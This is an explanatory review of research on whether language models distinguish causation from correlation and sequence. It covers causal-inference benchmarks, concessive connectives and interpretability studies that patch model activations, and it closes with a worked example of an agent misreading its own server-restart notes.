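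P(sales fell | do(high fees)) − P(sales fell | do(low fees)) = 0.40 − 0.40 = 0

The table alone can't establish this. The same figures would fit a world in which high fees cause a recession, which then reduces sales. In that world, the effect of the fees would be 0.24. Anyone interpreting the figures has to know or work out what causes what.

Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested both calculations in *Towards a Universal Causal Reasoner*. Their questions state which variables cause which and give the probabilities, so the model only has to work out the answer. The eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 got 23.4% of the contingency questions and 29.9% of the causal-effect questions right. GPT-5.4-mini got 39% and 58% on samples of 100 questions each. Both models did worse on contingencies, which involve no causal reasoning beyond the stated structure, so many of their errors probably came from the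 calculations.

Comparing two sets of harder questions is more informative about causal confusion. In some questions about effects or "what if" cases, a simpler calculation also gives the right answer, for example when a contingency equals the causal effect. Qwen3 answered 29.3% of these correctly, compared with 17.1% of the questions where the simpler calculation gives the wrong answer. A model that treats correlations as causal effects would show this pattern, but the first set of questions may also take fewer steps to solve.

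### Deducing causes from correlations alone

*Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduces Corr2Cause. Each problem describes two to six variables, named by letters, and lists which ones correlate and which are independent. It gives no numerical data and doesn't state what causes what. The model must decide whether a causal claim follows. The text states that the variables form a closed system, so no hidden cause can produce a correlation.

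A claim is valid only if it holds in every causal structure that fits the list. The towns above would give this list: fees, recession and falling sales all correlate with one another, but fees and falling sales are independent given recession. This means that once you know whether a town is in recession, its fees tell you nothing more about its sales. Three structures fit:

- Recession causes both high fees and falling sales.
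- High fees cause recession, which causes falling sales.
- Falling sales cause recession, which causes high fees.

"Recession is a common cause of high fees and falling sales" holds in only one of the three, so it is not valid. "Fees directly cause falling sales" holds in none. Most readers would choose the common cause because they know something about recessions, but that knowledge would not help them if the variables were labeled A, B and C.

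Correlations sometimes establish a cause. Suppose high fees and rainy weather each correlate with falling sales, but not with each other. If falling sales caused high fees, rain would correlate with fees too, whether rain caused falling sales or falling sales caused rain. The only structure that fits has fees and rain both causing falling sales. "Fees cause falling sales" is therefore valid if no other variables are involved, though nobody could be sure of that in a real town.

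A model that had learned only the slogan "correlation does not imply causation" would reject every claim. It would be right 85% of the time, because most of the claims are invalid, but its F1 for valid claims would be zero. Jin and colleagues therefore use F1 as their main score.

### From GPT-4 to reasoning models

None of the 17 models Jin and colleagues tested in 2023 did well without further training. The best was BART MNLI, a small model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, with an F1 of 33.4. GPT-4 scored 29.1, barely more than the 26.4 for calling every claim valid. About four out of five claims that GPT-4 accepted were invalid.

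Training on more than 200,000 examples raised the best score to 94.7. But that model's score fell to 55.5 when the researchers reworded the claims without changing their meaning, and to 67.9 when they renamed the variables from A, B, C to Z, Y, X. The model had evidently learned a lot about the wording of the examples, whether or not it had also learned the rules for inferring causes.

Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar (2025), in *Causal Reasoning in Pieces*, tested two reasoning models without training them on the task. Their prompt tells the model to follow the PC algorithm, a standard procedure for inferring causes from correlations, which has four steps:

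1. Draw a link between every pair of variables, then remove the link between any two that are independent, or independent given others. In the recession example, this removes the link between fees and sales.
2. Look for pairs of unlinked variables that share a neighbour. If the neighbour isn't what makes them independent, both must cause it. Fees and sales are independent only given recession, so this step adds no arrows. Fees and rain are independent without considering sales, so here both arrows point to sales.
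3. Add any arrows that the remaining rules require, for example to avoid a circle of causes.
4. Check whether the claim holds in every structure that is still possible.

They tried the procedure both as a single prompt and as four separate prompts, with a program passing each step's result to the next.

| Model and method | F1 | Share of accepted claims that are valid | Share of valid claims accepted |
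|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 2023 | 29.1 | 21% | 48% |
| DeepSeek-R1, one prompt | 64.6 | 53% | 82% |
| o3-mini, one prompt | 66.3 | 70% | 63% |
| DeepSeek-R1, four prompts | 79.8 | 73% | 88% |
| o3-mini, four prompts | 83.8 | 91% | 78% |

OpenAI's o3-mini handled the first two steps almost perfectly. It made most of its errors at the last step, where it had to check a claim against every remaining structure. The results show that both models can carry out a causal procedure when the prompt names it and lists its steps, but they don't show whether the models would use it unprompted. Both models date from early 2025, so stronger models from late 2026 may well do better.

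Roy and Parbhoo (2026) report higher scores in *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape*, but the scores are hard to interpret. In their method, a model proposes several causal structures. A separate program then asks the model yes-or-no questions, such as whether C would change if someone changed A, and gives more weight to the structures that fit the model's answers. GLM-5.1, an open reasoning model, scored 93.2 with this method and 34.2 without it.

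The method looks for a single best structure, but a Corr2Cause claim must hold in every structure that fits the correlations. In the recession example, changing the fees would affect sales in only one of the three structures, so the correlations don't answer the program's question and the model would have to guess. Roy and Parbhoo also treat correlations as enough to distinguish a common cause from a chain of causes, although by Jin and colleagues' rules they are not. Their larger test, with up to 24 variables, contains only invalid claims, so a program that always answered "invalid" would get a perfect score.

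GLM-5.1 also scored surprisingly far below o3-mini without the method, at 34.2 against 66.3. The prompt may account for the gap, since o3-mini's prompt explained the procedure. In Dai and colleagues' tests, small open models scored about the same as GLM-5.1. The eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 scored 33.0, presumably on the F1 scale, and training it on 66,603 other causal problems raised this to 42.5.

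### The same problem in symbols and in words

Dai and colleagues also found direct evidence that formal skill depends on how a problem is written. They wrote the same kinds of causal problems in mathematical symbols, as short computer programs and as stories about everyday events. The eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 solved 35.4% of the problems in symbols, 16.1% in code and 19.8% in stories.

Training didn't fully transfer between forms either. Training models on only one form raised accuracy on that form by 20.4 percentage points on average, but accuracy on the other two by only 7.6.

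Even the stories are far from ordinary prose, because they supply every probability the model needs and mark interventions with words such as "force". A newspaper report on parking fees and shop sales would probably omit most of the relevant correlations, and it wouldn't rule out other factors. A model that had mastered Corr2Cause would have little to calculate with in such a report. It would first have to recognize that the report describes only a correlation. Corr2Cause never tests this ability, because its premises always state that a relation is a correlation.

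## Do models understand concession, where an expected effect fails to occur?

The answer depends on whether the model has already learned which effect to expect. Even a small model from 2021 changes its predictions after "even so" when the events are familiar. But when a sentence with "although" is about invented things, the model has to infer the expected effect from the sentence itself, and all 17 models in the main test scored no better than guessing. None of them has more than 14 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for the strongest current models.

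### What a reader needs to know

Unlike a concession, a contrast does not depend on an expectation. *On the influence of discourse connectives on the predictions of humans* (2024) gives the example "The weather today is sunny, but yesterday it was rainy", which anyone who knows that sunny and rainy days differ can follow. In its example of a concession, a speaker says that a woman is a lawyer at a certain firm, "but she is not a bad person". Even a listener who has never heard of the firm can infer that the speaker expects its lawyers to be bad people.

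Concession can therefore test a model in two ways. If the model has learned what usually follows from an event, it should predict something else after "even so". Otherwise, it should be able to infer the expectation, as the listener does with the law firm.

Sometimes the text leaves out the effect that fails to occur. In an example from *Ma(r)king concessions in English and German*, a man has no car, which suggests that he can't get around, but he has a bike, which suggests that he can. The reader has to infer that the two facts conflict over whether he can get around.

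### Celebrating a failed test

Cong, Chersoni and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Effect of Discourse Connectives on Transformer Surprisal*, used stories from a 2015 psychology experiment. In one, Liz either aces or fails a history test. The last sentence says that she went home and celebrated wildly, with or without "Even so" at the start. The researchers measured each model's surprisal at "celebrated", and also tried "However" in place of "Even so".

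The table gives averages over all the stories for GPT-Neo, which has 1.3 billion parameters and is the largest of the three models Cong and colleagues tested. Surprisal is relative to the first row and is calculated from the differences they report. The last column gives people's ratings from the original experiment, from 1 (incoherent) to 5 (very coherent).

| Story | Surprisal at "celebrated" | People's rating |
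|---|---|---|
| She aced it. She celebrated. | 0 | 4.8 |
| She failed it. She celebrated. | 2.14 | 1.7 |
| She failed it. Even so, she celebrated. | 0.89 | 3.3 |
| She aced it. Even so, she celebrated. | 1.43 | 2.4 |
| She failed it. However, she celebrated. | 1.23 | none |
| She aced it. However, she celebrated. | 2.08 | none |

Without a connective, GPT-Neo's surprisal for celebrating was higher after a failure than after a success. "Even so" correctly reversed this. The reversed difference was only a quarter as large (0.54 against 2.14), but people's ratings also differed much less with "Even so" than without it. In the two smaller models, "Even so" did not produce a significant reversal.

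Cong and colleagues conclude that models distinguish concessive connectives from contrastive ones such as "however", because adding "however" had no significant overall effect in their analysis, but their own comparisons suggest otherwise. With "however", celebrating was significantly more surprising to all three models after a success, and in GPT-Neo the difference was larger than with "Even so" (0.86). This response is sensible because "however" usually signals concession in the PDTB, as Aktaş and Roth (2025) note in *Information-Theoretic and Prompt-Based Evaluation of Discourse Connective Edits in Instructional Text Revisions*. The results show that GPT-Neo can reverse an expectation, but they don't show that it distinguishes concession from contrast.

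The effect didn't appear in every language when the 2024 study repeated the test with Italian and Chinese versions of GPT-2. Connectives changed the Chinese model's predictions but didn't reliably reverse them. Neither connectives nor the story's plausibility affected the Italian model's predictions. The researchers think the main reason may be that many of the target verbs were missing from the models' vocabularies.

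### Putting in the wrong connective

Another way to test a model is to swap the connective for one that doesn't fit. In *Is Incoherence Surprising?*, Beyer, Loáiciga and Schlangen (2021) did this with European Parliament speeches and checked whether the swap lowered the probability a model assigned to the rest of the sentence.

GPT-2's surprisal rose in 86% of cases when "since" replaced a concessive "although", and in 61% when "although" replaced a causal "since". Both scores are above the 50% expected from guessing. If GPT-2 had merely favoured one of the two words, one score should have been high and the other low, so it probably distinguished concession from cause to some extent. Other swaps are harder to interpret because they can break the grammar. In one printed example, "We were also outraged, however, at the tolerance" becomes "outraged, since, at the tolerance", where the bad grammar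 alone should raise the surprisal of any competent English model.

Li, Allein and colleagues (2023) tested nine older systems in *When Do Discourse Markers Affect Computational Sentence Understanding?* and found that inappropriate connectives lowered accuracy more in systems that had learned more about connectives.

In *Pragmatic competence of pre-trained language models through the lens of discourse connectives*, Pandia, Cong and Ettinger (2021) set a harder problem. For example, Mr. Brown wants new glasses and new shoes, and the glasses are more urgent. "Therefore" fits if he then goes to the optician, while "however" fits if he goes to the shoe store. The two versions contain almost the same words, so a model has to compare what he does with what one would expect him to do in his situation.

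There were 30 such pairs, and a model had to choose the right kind of connective in both versions. Guessing would succeed on about a quarter of the pairs. The best of eight models succeeded on 30%, and the other seven on 10% or less, mostly because they preferred the same kind of connective in both versions. One of those seven, RoBERTa-large, had restored the original connective in 66% of ordinary PDTB examples but succeeded on only 10% of the pairs. Ordinary text evidently contains many other clues to the right connective.

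In *DiscoSense* (2022), Bhargava and Ng gave models a sentence and a connective and asked them to choose the best of four endings. The best model scored 65.9% and people scored 95.4%. The model made the most mistakes after words such as "however", "but" and "although", and few after "hence" and "because of that". Concession may be harder for models, but the endings may also be harder to predict, since an expectation can fail in many ways and a writer has more freedom after "but" than after "hence".

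### What is a wug?

In all these tests, a model can use what it knows about exams, shops and politics. *WUGNECTIVES* (Brubaker, Sheffield and colleagues, 2025) removed that help by inventing the things its sentences describe. "Wug" is a made-up word from a 1958 study of how children learn English. No model knows what wugs are, so it has to infer this from the connective and the rest of the sentence.

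Suppose someone says "Because I love leafy vegetables, I prefer wugs to daxes". Her love of leafy vegetables explains her preference, so wugs must be leafy vegetables.

Now suppose she says "Although I hate leafy vegetables, I prefer wugs to daxes". Someone who hates leafy vegetables would normally prefer whatever isn't one. "Although" signals that her preference goes against this expectation, so wugs must again be leafy vegetables. Swapping "love" and "hate" reverses both answers:

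| Sentence | Are wugs leafy vegetables? | Answer if "love" means yes and "hate" means no |
|---|---|---|
| Because I love leafy vegetables, I prefer wugs to daxes. | Yes | Yes |
| Because I hate leafy vegetables, I prefer wugs to daxes. | No | No |
| Although I hate leafy vegetables, I prefer wugs to daxes. | Yes | No |
| Although I love leafy vegetables, I prefer wugs to daxes. | No | Yes |

The last column shows why a test needs both connectives. A model that ignored the connective and relied only on "love" or "hate" would get every causal sentence right and every concessive one wrong.

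Brubaker and colleagues wrote 740 statements of this and two other kinds, using 41 connectives. They put each statement into 12 differently worded prompts, for a total of 8,880 items. One prompt, for example, uses the question "Can we conclude from this that blickets are feps?" They also varied which invented word filled which role, so that a bias toward one of the words wouldn't help. The 17 open models come from the Qwen2.5, OLMo 2 and Llama 3.1 families and have 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Every question has two possible answers, so random guessing would give 50% accuracy.

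| Relation | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Because I love leafy vegetables, I prefer wugs to daxes. | 13 of 17 models at least 5 points above chance |
| Concession | Although I hate leafy vegetables, I prefer wugs to daxes. | All 17 models at chance |
| Instance | I like wugs, for example, daxes are nice. (So daxes are wugs.) | Most models at chance, the best at 82% |
| Time order | Daxday happened once Wugfest took place. (So Wugfest started first.) | Uneven across models and connectives |

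The models' trouble with concession can't come only from the words "love", "hate" and "prefer", because the causal sentences contain them too. The rarity of some connectives doesn't explain it either, as Brubaker and colleagues found no significant link between a connective's frequency in a large text collection and the models' accuracy on it. But the causal results are not strong, as only one model scored above 75% both on sentences that give a reason and on sentences that give a result.

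### What a score of 50% can hide

Accuracy alone doesn't show why a model scores 50% on the concessive sentences. The model could be guessing, or it could be ignoring the connective some of the time and reading it correctly the rest. It could also be answering "No" to everything, perhaps because it treats no conclusion about wugs as certain.

Many models scored below 50% when "although" or "even though" opened the sentence, which suggests that they do sometimes ignore the connective. Guessing or always answering "No" wouldn't normally produce such scores, but relying on the word "love" or "hate" would.

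Brubaker and colleagues also found that even some of the best models did much worse on "even though" than on other connectives in sentences about time, such as "Wugfest happened even though Daxday took place". They take this as further evidence of a weakness with concession. But the expected answer, that Daxday started first, is doubtful, because a village can hold its fair even though the next village is holding one later that day. Low scores on these sentences may therefore not reflect a failure to understand concession.

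### Choosing the first event

High scores on time order can be misleading too. In about half of the temporal items, the connective marks the event in Arg1 as earlier. Most of these connectives, such as "then" and "afterwards", can't open the sentence, so the earlier event nearly always comes first in the text. A program that always chose the first event would be right 92.5% of the time without understanding any connective.

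In the other half, with connectives such as "after" and "once", the same program would score only 56.4%. A model that does well on both halves must be using more than position. The reasoning model and some of the larger instruction-tuned models did well on both, but the others were inconsistent. Brubaker and colleagues didn't establish whether any model follows the first-event rule, though the rule resembles the reliance on order of mention that Joshi and colleagues found in Llama 2.

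### Size, reasoning and real words

Neither larger models nor models trained to follow instructions did better overall with invented words. But a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning beat the ordinary versions of the same model on every relation except concession.

That comparison isn't quite fair. The reasoning model could write out its thoughts before answering, while for the ordinary models the researchers compared the probabilities of the possible answers straight after the question. The reasoning model's advantage may come partly from working through the problem first, which might also have helped the ordinary models.

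The researchers then replaced the invented words with real ones, as in "Because I love fruits, I prefer mangos to kale", and asked whether mangos are fruits. Accuracy rose, and larger models now did better than smaller ones. A model can answer this question without the sentence, so the improvement is weak evidence that models understand connectives. Concession improved least, and models with fewer than eight billion parameters did worst on it. If a model would answer correctly without the sentence but answers incorrectly with it, the sentence probably caused the error.

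A similar choice can be easy when the content is familiar. When models chose between "able" and "unable" after "so" or "yet" in *For What Reason?* (Bhattacharyya and Wein, 2026), an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 reached an F1 of 0.96, though on only 30 test sentences. There the model has to predict the outcome from the familiar fact that studying helps people pass exams, whereas with wugs it is given the outcome and has to infer a fact that would make it unexpected.

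### Does the answer really follow?

Brubaker and colleagues treat the answers as entailments, which must be true if the statement is. They acknowledge that this holds only for some properties. "Although I love tall buildings, I prefer Austin to New York" doesn't imply that Austin has no tall buildings, since it may just have fewer. They therefore chose properties that a thing either has or lacks, such as being an island. But their list also includes having mountains nearby, which looks like a matter of degree.

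Context can also remove the inference. Suppose friends are deciding whether to eat at a salad bar, the only place in town that serves wugs, and one says "Although I hate leafy vegetables, I prefer wugs to daxes". She may be giving one reason to stay away and one reason to go, in which case wugs could be sausages. The example of the man with a bike but no car follows the same pattern. Brubaker and colleagues recognise such readings but argue that they don't arise naturally without context.

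They are probably right about most readers, but they didn't test any people. Without a human score, we can't tell how much of the gap between "because" and "although" comes from the models and how much from sentences that are harder or less certain for everyone. Even in the familiar stories about Liz, people rated the sensible "even so" version only 3.3 out of 5.

### Newer models

There seem to be no published WUGNECTIVES results for larger models. The closest later test uses real edits to how-to guides. Aktaş and Roth took 100 cases in which an editor had replaced the connective at the start of a sentence, and three annotators judged whether each change was necessary, optional or wrong. Given the same five categories as the annotators, GPT-4.1-mini matched their majority answer in 43% of cases, while individual annotators matched it in 74% on average.

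In a separate task, where the model had to supply the missing connective, it did better when the right choice was clear. For the 19 edits that people judged either necessary or wrong, it favoured the connective they considered right in 14, the other one in 1, and neither in 4. However, most of the 100 edits were a matter of style, and the results don't separate concession from other relations.

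## What happens inside a model when it processes these relations?

A correct answer after "so" or "but" doesn't show how a model reached it. One model might work out what an event such as hunger normally leads to, while another might only match "but" with endings that contain "not". To tell such methods apart, researchers change values inside a model and see whether its answer changes. They have found parts of several small models that respond when one connective replaces another. But their experiments don't show whether a model represents cause separately from time order, or how it infers either one when the text has no connective.

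### Copying values from one run to another

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another, and an MLP, which processes each position separately. The numbers these parts produce are called activations. In activation patching, a researcher runs a model on two slightly different inputs, copies an activation from one run into the other, and checks whether the model's answer changes.

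*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates activation patching with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". If copying one activation from the Louvre run into the Colosseum run makes "Paris" a more probable next word than "Rome", that activation carries information about the landmark. The test can't reveal parts of the model that process both prompts the same way, such as those that handle English grammar.

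Miao and Kan apply the method to pairs such as "Bob is hungry, so" and "Bob is hungry, but". They look at connections, each of which carries the output of one head or MLP to a later one. The effect of a connection e is

g(e) = L(x_but | do(e = e_so)) − L(x_but)

Here x_but is the input with "but", and L measures how strongly the model favours "he goes to the canteen" over "the canteen is closed". The "do" term means the researchers set the connection to its value from the "so" run. If L is −4 before the change and −3 after it, the connection's effect is 1.

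Copying a value from the "so" run into the "but" run tests whether that value is enough to restore the "so" answer, while copying in the other direction tests whether the "so" answer depends on the value being replaced. If the answer depends on two values together, restoring only one in the "but" run will do nothing, although replacing either one in the "so" run would change the answer.

Testing connections one at a time is slow, because each test needs another run and GPT-2 medium has roughly 100,000 of them. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once:

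g(e) ≈ (z_so − z_but) · ∇L(x_but)

The first factor is the difference between the values the connection carries in the two runs. The second, the gradient, is the rate at which L would change if those values changed slightly. Two ordinary runs and one backward pass, which computes the gradients, provide both factors for every connection. Miao and Kan found this method to be about a thousand times faster.

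The estimate assumes that the rate stays the same throughout the change, which is often false. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) found that the estimates matched real patching only weakly on one task (R² = 0.27, where 1 is a perfect linear fit). In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) measured the error for the five components with the largest true effects. On three tasks with the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the error averaged between 20% and 53% of the range of true effects. The method can still find a useful group of connections, as Syed and colleagues showed on tasks with known answers, but the rank of any single connection is uncertain until someone patches it directly.

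### A small circuit for choosing an ending

Miao and Kan built 27,754 test items from corpora annotated in the PDTB, RST and SDRT frameworks. Each item keeps the first argument and swaps the connective. GPT-4o-mini wrote an ending to fit the new connective, and the model being tested has to choose between that ending and the original.

The model studied was GPT-2 medium, an OpenAI model from 2019. It learned the format by choosing between real and mismatched endings, but was then right on only 46% of the items with the original connective and 58% of those with the new one. Further training on separate PDTB items raised its accuracy to 80% on both.

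The researchers then collected the connections with the largest estimated effects for each of 13 PDTB relations. Such a set is called a circuit. To test it, they patched the whole set and calculated its faithfulness:

faithfulness = ΔL(patched) / ΔL(full model)

ΔL is the model's score for the original ending minus its score for the new one. If ΔL is 7 for the full model and 6.3 for the patched model, faithfulness is 90%. On average, about 200 connections, or 0.2% of the total, restored roughly 90% of the full model's ΔL, while random sets of the same size restored almost none of it.

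Some of this probably comes from general skill at predicting words. A circuit for a different task, choosing "John" after "John and Mary went to a bar. Mary gave a beer to", levelled off at about 50%. Before normalisation, the circuits for Reason and Result scored lower than most others, which Miao and Kan take as a sign that GPT-2 struggles with causal relations.

The PDTB circuits transferred well to the other frameworks. With about 200 connections, they nearly matched circuits found directly in the RST and SDRT data. Transfer to SDRT was the hardest, with only 50% faithfulness at 100 connections. SDRT's dialogues contain fragments such as "think clay is in abundance this game", which are rare in PDTB's *Wall Street Journal* text.

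However, GPT-2 did little better than chance before it was trained on this task. The circuits therefore show how a model trained to choose these endings does so, and may not exist in a model trained only on ordinary text. GPT-2 could also have learned a shortcut, such as matching "but" with a negative ending, because Miao and Kan told GPT-4o-mini to try "negation or contrastive signal" when writing endings for connectives such as "but". Results were similar for 65 endings that Miao wrote by hand, but a person is also likely to write something negative after "but".

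### Do cause, time and contrast share a circuit?

Any two of the 13 circuits share between 80 and 120 of their 200 strongest connections, whereas two random sets of 200 would share fewer than one on average. This overlap might suggest that the causal, temporal and comparison circuits have a common core, with a separate part for each relation.

The shared connections may have little to do with discourse, though. Every item asks the model to read two endings and choose one, so these connections could be used for that task instead.

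The remaining connections also don't have to be specific to a relation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a single copying task, varying only how common the words were. The circuits looked different, yet connections found only with rare words also helped with common ones, and vice versa. Even repeated searches under the same conditions gave different circuits. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025), this happens because small fluctuations in the importance scores determine which connections are selected. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that rephrasing an input can also produce a substantially different circuit.

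As a rough comparison, when Bhattacharyya and Wein added worked examples to a prompt for their own task, only 51% of the 1,000 strongest connections stayed the same, or 34% for sentences with negative verbs. The overlap Miao and Kan found between different relations is thus about as large as the overlap can be between two prompts for the same task, although the two studies used different models and cut-offs.

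A better test is whether a circuit for one relation works for another. Miao and Kan tried each circuit on the other 12 relations and found that overlap didn't predict faithfulness (r = −0.007). This supports the warning against relying on overlap, though all the pairs overlapped to a similar degree, so a correlation would have been hard to detect.

The choice of connectives causes a further problem for separating cause from time. These are the replacements they used for four connectives:

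| Original | Replacements |
|---|---|
| so | because, however, by comparison, for example, in other words |
| because | so, however, by comparison, for example, in other words |
| then | because, however, by comparison, for example, previously |
| previously | so, however, by comparison, for example, then |

Miao and Kan replace "then" with "because", which changes both the order of events and the causal claim. A connection inside the model that responds to this swap could be tracking either one. Swapping "so" with "then", or "because" with "previously", would isolate the causal link because the order of events stays the same, but Miao and Kan test neither swap.

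### "Able" after "so", "unable" after "yet"

Bhattacharyya and Wein's task allows less variation in wording. A model completes sentences such as "He slept well last night, yet he was ___ to run this morning" with "able" or "unable". Without worked examples, Mistral 7B reached an F1 of 0.80 and Llama 3 8B reached 0.96.

For patching, the researchers added four worked examples to the prompt and compared sentences that differed in the connective or in a negation. They measured the result with a normalised logit difference. A logit is a model's raw score for a word before it converts the scores into probabilities, and LD is the logit of one answer minus that of the other:

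NLD = (LD_patched − LD_base) / (LD_source − LD_base)

The base is the sentence that receives the copied activation, and the source is the sentence that supplies it. An NLD of 0 means the patch had no effect, and an NLD of 1 means the model's preference became the same as it was for the source sentence.

In Llama, copying attention outputs at "so" or "yet" could change the answer in the early and middle layers. Copying them at the last word of the prompt could change it in somewhat later layers. Copying the model's whole state at the last word flipped the answer starting at about layer 15 of 32.

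The decision is already present halfway through the model. This is informative, whereas a flip near the top would have been inevitable, because the model computes its answer from the final state. Bhattacharyya and Wein conclude that the early and middle layers interpret the connective, the middle layers combine it with the rest of the sentence, and the later layers mostly pass the decision on.

Some layers tended to push the model towards the same word whichever word was correct. The researchers measured this by comparing each layer's attention output with the direction that raises the score of "able" relative to "unable". Layers 2, 3, 8, 10 and 12 tended to push towards "unable", and layers 6, 7, 15 and 22 towards "able". This measures only a layer's direct effect on the final scores, not its effect through later layers. Still, a layer that always pushes towards "able" will seem to help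 whenever "able" is correct, even if its output doesn't depend on the relation.

### Counting negatives instead of inferring causes

To stop models from simply pairing "so" with "able", Bhattacharyya and Wein included negative verbs and explicit negation. But a model could still solve the task by counting the negative elements:

| First clause | Negatives in the clause | After "so" | After "yet" |
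|---|---|---|---|
| He studied hard | 0 | able | unable |
| He did not study hard | 1 | unable | able |
| She breaks rules | 1 | unable | able |
| She did not break rules | 2 | able | unable |

If "yet" counts as a negative, the answer is "able" when the total number of negatives is even and "unable" when it is odd. Applying this rule requires no knowledge of exams, teams or what causes what.

Other sentences would reveal whether a model relies on this rule. In "The alarm failed, so the thief was ___ to get in", the rule gives "unable" because the verb is negative and the connective is "so", but a reader who knows what alarms are for will answer "able". A model that got such sentences right would have to be using something closer to causal knowledge.

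The study used probes, small classifiers that try to read a property from a model's activations. At "so" or "yet", attention heads around layer 10 carried information about whether the verb was positive or negative, and whether the whole clause was. Counting negatives would require this information, but understanding the sentence might too, so the probes can't show which the model is doing.

A successful probe also doesn't prove that the model uses the information in its answer. In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) tested models with up to 72 billion parameters on questions whose premises contradict common sense, for example by stating that smoking prevents lung cancer. A probe recovered the answer that the premises support at least 96.9% of the time, while the models' own yes-or-no answers were right 35% to 53% of the time.

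### Relations without a connective

Patching "so" and "but" finds parts of a model that respond to the difference between those words. A model may use other parts to infer an implicit relation, but neither of the main patching experiments tests whether it does.

Miao and Kan ran a small test on 100 sentence pairs without connectives, such as "Girls like math" and "Boys like sports". They overwrote parts of a circuit with values from an unrelated sentence and measured how much the model's prediction changed. Overwriting the comparison circuit had the largest effect, followed by the equivalence circuit, while overwriting the conjunction circuit had little effect. They take this as evidence that the model tends to treat such pairs as contrasts. The test compares similarity with contrast, so it doesn't show how GPT-2 distinguishes causal relations from temporal ones.

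In *Probing LLMs for Multilingual Discourse Generalization Through a Unified Label Set*, Eichin, Liu and colleagues (2025) cover more relations and larger models. They trained probes on the attention patterns of 23 models, the largest with about 70 billion parameters. Their corpora cover 13 languages and include many implicit relations. The best probe identified the relation in about 58% of cases. In the model with the best probe, accuracy rose quickly in the early layers and levelled off around layers 10 to 15.

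Temporal relations and a broad class that groups causes with contrast and concession were both harder to read from the activations than topic changes or the organisation of a text. Within that broad class, contrast and concession were among the easiest relations to identify, and explanations were among the hardest. But some of these differences may come from how often a connective signals the relation. Eichin and colleagues only read the activations without changing them, so they can't show which activations affect a model's answers.

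### An experiment on cause and time

To separate causal relations from temporal ones, researchers need texts in which the order of events stays the same while the causal link changes. *Separating causal texts from non-causal texts is not evidence of entropy production* (2026) lists the lack of such texts as a limitation. It compares texts in which a chain of causes fixes the order of the sentences with texts in which nothing fixes it, so its measure might respond to any fixed order, whether or not it is causal.

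One suitable design would start with "The blue can holds weedkiller and the red can holds water." The story continues: "On 5 May, Anna emptied the blue can over the roses. On 8 May, the roses died." No connective links the two events, and changing one word at a time gives four versions:

| Can | Roses died | Did emptying the can kill the roses? | Which came first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 8 May | Yes | Emptying the can |
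| Red | 8 May | No | Emptying the can |
| Blue | 2 May | No | The roses' death |
| Red | 2 May | No | The roses' death |

Changing the can changes only the causal answer when the death is on 8 May, and changing the date changes only the answer about order when the can is red. People would first have to confirm that they read the stories this way, and the model would have to answer both questions correctly.

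The researchers could then keep both deaths on 8 May and copy activations from the blue-can story into the red-can story to find which parts of the model change the causal answer. Changing the date in the red-can story would identify the parts that affect the answer about order. Half of the stories should put the weedkiller in the red can, since an activation might otherwise encode only the can's colour. Half should also mention the death first, to separate the order of events from the order in which the story mentions them.

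To test whether the two sets of parts are separate, the researchers would copy each set between stories that differ in both the can and the date. If copying the "order" parts changes only the answer about order, and copying the "cause" parts changes only the answer about cause, the model probably represents the two separately. If copying either set changes both answers, the model may rely on a single representation of one event leading to another. Direct patching would be safer than the gradient estimate here, and the result should hold for new stories and other wordings.

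The place in the text where copying works would also help show when the model infers the causal link. These models process text from left to right, so their activations at the end of the story can't depend on a question that comes later. If copying those activations changes the causal answer, the model had already computed something about the link before it reached the question. If copying works only at the words of the question, the model may infer the cause only when it processes the question.

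## What do these confusions mean for reasoning about the consequences of actions?

A model that mistakes sequence for cause may draw the wrong conclusion from what happens after it acts. Evidence that this leads to bad decisions is still mostly indirect. Models from 2024 often treated independent steps in a recipe as if one depended on the other, and GPT-5.2 diagnosed computer faults less well when its instructions favoured the earliest anomaly. No study seems to have tested whether models that confuse cause and sequence in text also choose worse actions.

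An AI agent that looks after a website's servers might write in its notes, "I restarted the server. The fault cleared." If the agent later reads this as cause and effect, rather than only as a sequence of events, it has a reason to restart the server next time. Unless the first restart helped clear the fault, the note doesn't support the prediction that another will help.

### A restart that hardly matters

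Suppose that faults of this kind clear within ten minutes in 80% of cases if nobody touches the server, and in 82% of cases after a restart. In the "do" notation from the parking-fee example, the effect of restarting is

P(clears | do(restart)) − P(clears | do(nothing)) = 0.82 − 0.80 = 0.02

Suppose that 80 of every 100 server faults clear without a restart and 82 clear with one. An agent that restarts the server for every fault can record "restarted, then cleared" 82 times out of 100. Unless restarts sometimes prolong a fault, 80 of those 82 faults would have cleared anyway. The agent's notes are accurate and put the events in the right order, but it has no notes on faults it left alone, so it can't tell that restarting makes little difference.

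Having notes on both kinds of case doesn't always help. Suppose that half of the faults are minor and half are stubborn, and that engineers mostly restart the server for the stubborn ones. Their records of 1,000 faults might look like this:

| | Restarted | Cleared | Left alone | Cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor faults | 100 | 97 | 400 | 380 |
| Stubborn faults | 400 | 268 | 100 | 65 |
| All | 500 | 365 | 500 | 445 |

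P(clears | restart) is the share of faults that cleared among those where someone happened to restart the server, here 365/500, or 0.73. For the faults left alone, the share is 0.89. These records make restarting look harmful, although it raises the chance of recovery by two percentage points for both minor and stubborn faults. P(clears | do(restart)) is still 0.82, because it describes what would happen if someone restarted the server for every fault.

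Lange and Kording (2025), in *Causality in the human niche*, define a causal model as any model that separates an agent's actions from its observations. They also point out that agents can test whether a correlation is causal by acting. If a light and a switch always change together, someone else could be controlling both, but flipping the switch yourself at an arbitrary moment shows whether it controls the light.

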